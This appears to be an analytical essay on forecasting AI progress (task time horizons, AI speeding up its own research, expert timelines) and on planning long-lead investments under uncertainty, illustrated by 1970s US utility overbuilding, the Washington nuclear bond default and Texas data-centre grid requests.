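OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam concludes from this and similar data from Google that the famous charts of AI capability greatly overstate the level and growth of useful ability. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks, and nine minutes at Google. The usual extrapolations put this 80% horizon at 33 times his OpenAI figure.

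The choice of success rate accounts for much of the disagreement about growth. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon on real work is much shorter than on METR's tasks, but it grows almost as fast. At 80%, it has barely grown. Agents have become more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The calculation extends a curve well beyond the two groups it is based on, and researchers probably gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, so the 19-month figure is especially uncertain. Still, the second row is more relevant to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

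Results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, 50% horizons would reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons would reach only hours or days.

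### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The main argument for a future trend break is that AI could speed up the research that improves it, a feedback loop that AI Impacts asked researchers about. For the loop to cause a trend break, AI has to do a large share of the research, its help has to speed up the whole process, and the gains have to keep producing further gains instead of tapering off.

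AI is clearly doing a growing share of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI's success rates are more informative, and they show that most tasks of four to eight hours remain unsolved.

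When AI does a larger share of the work, the whole doesn't speed up by the same amount, because the remaining work becomes the bottleneck. If AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all of it together gets done only 1.85 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

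METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, provides the best evidence of an overall speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

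The finding depends partly on models that the public can't use. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by the old growth rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave planners relying on METR's judgment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

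The 1.9 figure has other explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its growth rate but not that of the best models overall. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index is consistent with this. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't strictly contradict METR's statement about compute, which covers only training. METR warns that its starting period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

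Even a real doubling of the pace would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Suppose AI's help produces one extra doubling of research efficiency, and each extra doubling leads to r more. If r is 0.5, the gains are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which add up to two doublings in total. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth keeps accelerating until something else, such as the supply of chips, limits it. Anthropic's 1.9 is an estimate of the speed-up so far and is only weak evidence about r.

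One experiment suggests that AI agents' own contributions soon become expensive. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human effort costs roughly $2,500 for each further 1% gain. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best AI models achieved gains of 1% and 1.5%, and the others did worse. But the models worked alone on a heavily optimised program, while at Anthropic AI models mostly assist researchers. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

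### From trends to dates

The AI Futures Project turns these trends into forecasts. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers choose the time horizon such a system would need, convert it into the effective compute required, and estimate when developers will reach that level. The model also includes AI speeding up research before that point.

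*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

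A simple extrapolation shows how much these choices matter. Going from Mythos's 80% horizon of four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about nine doublings. Starting in spring 2026, that would take until spring 2029 if each doubling takes four months, until mid-2030 at 5.5 months, and until mid-2031 at seven. Raising the target to three working years would add about six months at the fastest rate. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than all of these dates because progress can accelerate in his model.

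Critics of the group's original 2025 forecast objected that it had many adjustable parameters and almost no data to support faster-than-exponential growth. The modellers corrected several mistakes and agreed that the number of adjustable parameters was a reason for distrust, but argued that leaving out important effects for lack of data would be worse. That is a fair defence of using judgment, but it also means the resulting dates are closer to expert opinion than to a measured trend.

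The group has also changed its dates. It first moved them later than the scenario's 2027. In April it moved them earlier, and the AI Futures Project's August update moved them slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo's November forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is earlier still. But if dependable performance on real work improved only as slowly as OpenAI's 80% figures suggest, the same nine doublings would take fourteen years instead of three.

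## Planning decisions with long lead times

A company that has to order a power plant this year must do so before it knows whether AI will take three years or fourteen to handle year-long tasks dependably. Its forecast may be wrong, so it needs to know what each possible error would cost and whether it could still change its plans afterwards. American electric utilities have faced this problem twice. In the 1970s, demand growth slowed sharply after they had ordered new plants. Now data centre companies are requesting far more power than regulators expect them to use.

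### Power plants for demand that never came

Electricity use in the United States grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the trend line, without considering economic growth or the price of electricity. Demand doubles every ten years at the old rate and every 27 at the new one. A utility that planned for ten more years of 7.1% growth and got 2.6% would have overestimated demand by 54% at the end of that period.

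Electricity had been getting cheaper in real terms for twenty years, but from 1970 to 1982 its price rose by about 4% a year. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the industry's forecasts were too high because the economy slowed unexpectedly and because utilities either thought the higher prices would not last or underestimated how much customers would cut back. Including the price in the model would have helped, but the forecaster would then have had to predict the price as well.

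The utilities took about a decade to correct their forecasts. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the American government laboratory NREL, gives the growth rate they expected over the following ten years.

| Year of forecast | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth per year | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

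The revisions all went in the same direction, as they did with official solar projections, but here the forecasts had been too high. Utilities at first treated the slow growth as an anomaly and expected the old trend to return, and they kept finishing plants they had already begun. Their reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, rose from 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%.

Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, or about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. Almost $10 billion (in 1982 dollars) was tied up in abandoned units at 26 sites. The cancellations happened partly because demand was slow and partly because the real cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. Utilities cancelled fewer than half as many coal units. The cost of coal plants had risen less, and they took 40–50% less time to build, so a utility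 could order them later, when it knew more about demand.

Regulators might have caught some of these errors, but GAO's *Electricity Planning* found that most states relied on the utilities' own forecasts and approved investments with little scrutiny. States that looked more closely often arrived at very different estimates of how much power they would need.

### The Washington reactors

The most expensive lesson came from the Pacific Northwest. GAO reports that in the late 1960s, the region's utilities and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power there, forecast that electricity demand would grow 5.6% a year and triple between 1970 and 1990. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants.

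An association of utilities compiled the regional forecasts from more than 115 of Bonneville's customers. According to Financial History (2022), the association forecast in 1974 that demand would average 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82. It lowered this forecast to 17,789 megawatts in 1977 and 16,105 in 1981. Actual demand was 15,105 megawatts, so the 1974 forecast was 27% too high. The excess of about 4,100 megawatts was larger than the last two plants' combined capacity of 2,500 megawatts.

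The forecast was built from 115 others that were far from independent. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body that Congress set up in 1980, describes the procedure in its history of the project. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so Bonneville prepared their forecasts. The utilities sent these to the association, which added up all the forecasts and reported the total to Bonneville. Most of the other utilities extended the growth of the previous two or three years. Adding more forecasts of this kind could not reduce the error they shared.

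In July 1976, 88 utilities signed contracts that obliged them to pay for the fourth and fifth plants even if the plants never produced power. There had been warnings. By September 1974, American utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Shortly before the signing deadline, Bonneville's consultants reported that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it in new nuclear plants. Bonneville withheld the study until October, then dismissed it.

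Seattle's city council turned down a 10% share in the two plants in July 1976, the same month the other utilities signed. An environmental group had sued the city, and in the settlement Seattle agreed to commission an independent forecast. Unlike the regional forecast, it assumed that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive. The independent forecast concluded that the city could meet most of its future needs through conservation.

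The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. To pay for the plants it was already backing, Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold in four years, which gave customers another reason to save electricity. The Supply System abandoned the fourth and fifth plants in 1982. In August 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. It completed only one of the five plants.

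The forecast was only one cause of the default. Construction was badly managed, interest rates were very high, and the immediate trigger was a court ruling that Washington's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts. But without the forecast, the utilities would have had little reason to sign.

### Requests for power in Texas

Feinstein (2026), writing for the Sightline Institute, argues that utilities in the Northwest are repeating a mistake of the 1970s by using speculative projections to justify new gas plants. The comparison is fair as a warning, but planners in the 1970s extrapolated from past demand, while planners today receive requests for specific amounts of power at specific sites and have to guess how many of those customers are serious.

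In Texas, requests for new grid connections far exceed likely demand. By July 2026, large customers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for 474 gigawatts of new connections. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that about 90% of this was for data centres and that the grid's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts. The data centres' share, about 427 gigawatts, is more than 200 times OpenAI's capacity in 2025.

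The chair of the state's utility commission has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and ERCOT's chief executive has said that the official forecast is higher than the growth he expects, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of the load that developers build. It assumes that data centres run at full power when demand peaks.

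| Share of data-centre requests built | Added demand | Increase over the 2026 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 GW | 23% |
| 10% | 43 GW | 47% |
| 25% | 107 GW | 117% |
| 50% | 213 GW | 234% |

Connection requests pile up because applying costs little compared with the value of a connection. A developer who needs one site can apply at four, build at whichever connects fastest and withdraw the other applications. Until then, the queue shows four times that developer's real demand, though each application looks genuine.

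Texas planners try to discount such requests by making them harder and more expensive to submit. A 2025 law requires anyone requesting 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state. Applicants must also control their site and make financial commitments before ERCOT will study the project. Since February 2026, utilities have had to supply a minimum set of information before ERCOT includes a customer in its forecast.

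Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most applicants also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter ERCOT's first joint study of these requests. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which developers who withdraw would get back only 20% of what remains after they pay the utility's costs.

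The deposit for a one-gigawatt data centre is $50 million, and a developer who withdrew could lose $40 million or more of it. Suppose a connection is worth $500 million to a developer who builds and nothing to one who doesn't. If the probability of building is p, applying is worthwhile when 500p is greater than 40(1 − p), or when p is above 7.4%. The deposit therefore deters only the most speculative applicants, and a developer with a 10% chance of building would still apply. A small refund also discourages developers from withdrawing once they have paid. According to the National Law Review, regulators may increase the refund for this reason.

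Planners still have to estimate what share of the remaining projects will go ahead. If 427 one-gigawatt projects each had an independent 10% chance, total demand would almost certainly be between 30 and 55 gigawatts. But the projects all depend on the same AI boom. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the boom continues and developers build 30% of the projects, and a 75% chance that it fades and they build 3.3%. The average is still 10%, or 43 gigawatts, but actual demand would be either 128 gigawatts or 14. If planners applied the average to the whole queue, they would build a grid for 43 gigawatts, which would be either far too small or far too large.

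Texas then had an interruption that counting connection requests could not have predicted. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Approvals stopped, and ERCOT suspended its joint study. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Officials warned that the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

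In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for these projects. The state's environmental regulator resumed them in November, shortly after Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes both events.

By 3 December, 95% of the audited projects had answered a survey of more than 250 questions, and ERCOT planned to finish the audit a week later. The answers should help it identify duplicates and weak projects. But outsiders will be able to check very little, because developers of only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to publishing their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A pause in grid connections doesn't stop all construction, because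 some developers build their own power plants. The same pause could therefore require opposite forecasts from a company that sells gas turbines and one that builds power lines.

### When preparing early pays

*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) examined the utilities' failed forecasts and recommended that planners use decision analysis, which compares plans by the cost and probability of each outcome. Its simplest version gives a rule for acting before a trend breaks.

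Suppose preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L if the break happens. A planner who prepares pays C for certain. One who doesn't prepare loses L with probability p, an expected loss of pL. Preparing is cheaper on average if C is less than pL, or

p > C/L.

If preparation costs $10 million and would avoid a $60 million loss, the threshold probability is 10/60, or 16.7%. If preparation would prevent only half of that loss, the threshold doubles to 33.3%. The rule assumes the planner can afford the loss. A company should prepare at a lower probability if the loss would bankrupt it.

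The rule also applies to slowdowns. A utility might pay 10 extra to build in stages, so that it can stop early and save 60 if demand collapses. Other measures reduce the loss itself. The Texas law, for example, requires large new customers to accept power cuts in certain emergencies, so underestimating demand does less harm to everyone else. If this halved the loss from being unprepared, a break would have to be twice as likely to justify spending 10 on preparation.

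Three of the ten experts discussed earlier expect a trend break by 2035. Combining all ten probabilities gives 28.4% with the linear pool, 11.3% with the geometric mean of odds and 2% with the median. Only the linear pool's result is above the 16.7% threshold. Two planners with the same experts, costs and losses would therefore make opposite decisions if one used the linear pool and the other used either of the others.

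### Paying for the chance to wait

As a third choice, a planner can often spend a small amount now to keep open the option of preparing later. A utility might buy land, apply for permits and reserve a place in the queue for transformers, but delay construction until it sees a signpost.

Suppose this costs 2 now and another 10 if the signpost appears. If a break is coming, there is an 80% chance of seeing it in time, and there are no false alarms. Without a break the plan costs 2. With a break, it costs 12 if the planner sees it in time and 62 otherwise. The expected cost is therefore

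2 + p(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60) = 2 + 20p.

If the chance of seeing the break in time is only 20%, the same calculation gives 2 + 50p. The table compares the expected costs.

| Probability of a break | Do nothing | Prepare at once | Staged, 80% seen in time | Staged, 20% seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% (linear pool) | 17.0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| 11.3% (geometric mean of odds) | 6.8 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
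| 2.0% (median) | 1.2 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

With an 80% chance of seeing the break in time, the staged plan is the cheapest at both 28.4% and 11.3%, so the choice between those two formulas no longer matters. At the median's 2%, doing nothing is still the cheapest, but the staged plan costs only 1.2 more. If 28.4% is right, doing nothing costs 9.4 more than the staged plan. A planner who doesn't know which formula to trust therefore has a good reason to choose the staged plan.

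The staged plan's advantage depends on having enough time to act. If the probability of a break is 28.4%, the staged plan is cheaper than preparing at once only when the chance of seeing the break in time is above 64%. If that chance is below 24%, the staged plan is never the cheapest of the three, whatever the probability of a break. False alarms also add to its cost. If the signpost appeared in a third of the cases without a break, the staged plan would cost slightly more than preparing at once, at the same 28.4% probability of a break.

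Lead time largely determines whether a warning comes early enough. Suppose a grid can supply 64 gigawatts to data centres and new lines take six years to build. If demand doubles every three years, the utility has to start building when demand reaches 16 gigawatts, a quarter of the limit. If demand doubles every year, it has to start at one gigawatt, when a sceptic could reasonably say that demand is too low to justify new lines. In the 1960s, when electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year, a utility with the same lead time could wait until it was using two thirds of its capacity.

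### Planning for several futures

Several planning methods try to avoid relying on a single forecast. In *scenario planning*, planners start with the decision they face and list the forces that could affect it. They develop a few consistent stories from the forces that are both uncertain and important, test their plans in each story, and choose signposts that would show which one is coming true. For a Texas utility, the main uncertainties might be the demand for AI and whether the state allows new connections, which together give four scenarios. If demand were strong and the state froze new connections for a long time, customers would build their own power plants, so new power lines could stand unused even during a boom.

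Scenario planning can reveal problems like this one, but the choice of scenarios is somewhat arbitrary. Scenarios presented together also look equally likely, even though one might have a 60% chance and another 2%. If planners then choose the one that seems most reasonable, they are again relying on a single forecast, which took longer to produce.

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, tests plans in many more futures. The analysts choose the candidate plans and the goals, then use a computer model to calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions that make a plan fail, change the plan to handle them and run the model again. A common measure is *regret*, which is how much more a plan costs than the plan that would have been best with hindsight. For the example above, the regrets are:

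| Plan | No break | Break seen in time | Break seen too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare at once | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Staged plan | 2 | 2 | 52 |

Preparing at once has the smallest maximum regret, but this measure doesn't account for probability. A planner who used it alone would prepare at once even if the break had a one-in-a-million chance, and would exhaust the budget by doing the same for every other imaginable disaster.

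A better use of the method is to start with a decision and work out which probabilities would justify it. With an 80% chance of seeing the break in time, the staged plan is the cheapest whenever the probability of a break is between 5% and 40%. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree that it lies in that range. However, analysts still make judgments about probability when they decide how extreme the model's assumptions may be. The model is also expensive to build, and even thousands of runs won't reveal a possibility that they all leave out, such as a governor's order.

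In the *adaptive pathways* method, planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being sufficient, estimate when those conditions might arrive, and subtract the lead time of the next measure to find the latest date for a decision. Suppose a grid has room for 20 more gigawatts of demand and new lines take six years to build. If demand grows by two gigawatts a year, the spare capacity lasts ten years, so construction has to start within four. If demand grows by four gigawatts a year, the spare capacity lasts five years and the utility is already a year late. The method produces a map of possible sequences of measures and the points at which planners have to choose between them. It works best when conditions change gradually, because a sudden jump can take planners past several of these points at once.

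*Real options* analysis calculates the value of flexibility. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to invest later, such as the land and permits provide in the staged plan. Its value is the expected cost of the best plan without the option minus the expected cost with it, before paying for the option itself. At a break probability of 28.4%, the best plan without the option costs 10 and waiting with the option costs 5.7, so the option is worth 4.3 and is well worth buying at 2. It is worth 4.5 at 11.3%, but only 0.8 at 2%. Its value peaks at 6.7 at the 16.7% threshold, where the choice between preparing and doing nothing is hardest. The formulas banks use to price financial options rely on market prices for the underlying asset. There is no market price for a trend break in AI, so a planner has to use estimates like those in this example, and the calculated value is only as reliable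 as they are.

After their losses, American utilities relied on something like real options. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) describes an industry that was building few large coal plants and counting on gas plants, which it could add quickly if demand rose. Hudson also notes that many utilities had reasons to keep their forecasts slightly low, because this protected them from pressure to commit to big plants.

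This flexibility was limited because the utilities would all have used it at the same time. NREL calculated that if demand growth were one percentage point above the forecast and gas plants filled the gap, the country would need about 15% more natural gas by around 2000. Anyone who waits until AI demand is clear to order transformers faces the same problem. Other buyers will see the same signpost and may order too, so waits that have almost doubled since 2021 could get longer just when the planner needs to act. A company relying on today's lead times would then overestimate its chance of acting in time.

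Evidence that these methods improve decisions is hard to obtain. Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell, whose planners described an oil price shock before one happened in 1973. But people tell this story because the scenario came true, so it is weak evidence of how often scenarios help. Seattle's refusal to join the two reactors is a better documented success. The city compared several ways of meeting demand instead of accepting one growth rate, and it avoided contracts that ruined the project's credit. However, the city's study also contained a better forecast, so the case supports including prices in forecasts at least as much as it supports any planning method.

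### What two reviews advise

The National Research Council recommends using several forecasting methods for the same question. It cites the forecaster John Vanston, who distinguishes five views of the future, including extrapolation from the past and expert judgment, and proposes using at least two of them. It also cites Joseph Martino's advice to consider political and social influences as well as technical and economic ones. This advice could have helped the Northwest's utilities in 1974, when they used only one method and did no political analysis. But a second method helps only if it does not rest on the same assumption as the first.

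The council also suggests involving the people who will make the decision, so that they know what the forecast assumes. This would probably have mattered in the Northwest, where many managers signed contracts based on a regional total without knowing how the association had produced it. The council's idea of a "persistent" forecast that experts update at regular intervals suits AI particularly well, because the latest results of the best-known survey took 21 months to publish.

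Sarma and colleagues examine a common argument for assuming that AGI will arrive soon, which is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They give it some weight, but point out that the harms of excessive caution are harder to see. Early regulation may favour large companies over small ones and keep some research from ever starting. They also object that the argument can justify almost any spending if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. In the threshold rule, a very large L pushes C/L towards zero. Planners can avoid this by asking how much of the loss a particular measure would prevent, because a measure that hardly reduces the loss has a high threshold however terrible the catastrophe.

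They recommend prioritising measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. For other measures, the right time to act depends on the subject. Security rules should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells them, since a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up retraining programmes and benefits, so they have to prepare them in advance. This amounts to a staged plan, in which governments spend a little now and more if job losses occur.

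Their advice on signposts is less consistent. The summary calls for explicit triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against tying automatic responses to indicators, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They observe that AI systems have already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without policy changing dramatically after any of them.

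An organisation that sees a signpost in time but then spends two years debating what it means has still missed the break. In the example, this delay could reduce the chance of acting in time from 80% to 20% and make the staged plan more expensive than preparing at once. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance on who measures the signpost, who decides and by what date, and to commit automatically only to low-cost steps such as permits and designs.

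Some of the proposed signposts are already close. Anthropic claims that its models led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, just over half of the proposed 50% trigger. Another trigger is autonomous work on software projects of several weeks, and the leading models' time horizon of about a working week is not far from that. These measures don't exactly match the triggers, but an agency that adopted the triggers in April 2026 may have to decide within months whether they have been met, far less time than it takes to build a power line or train a new group of inspectors.
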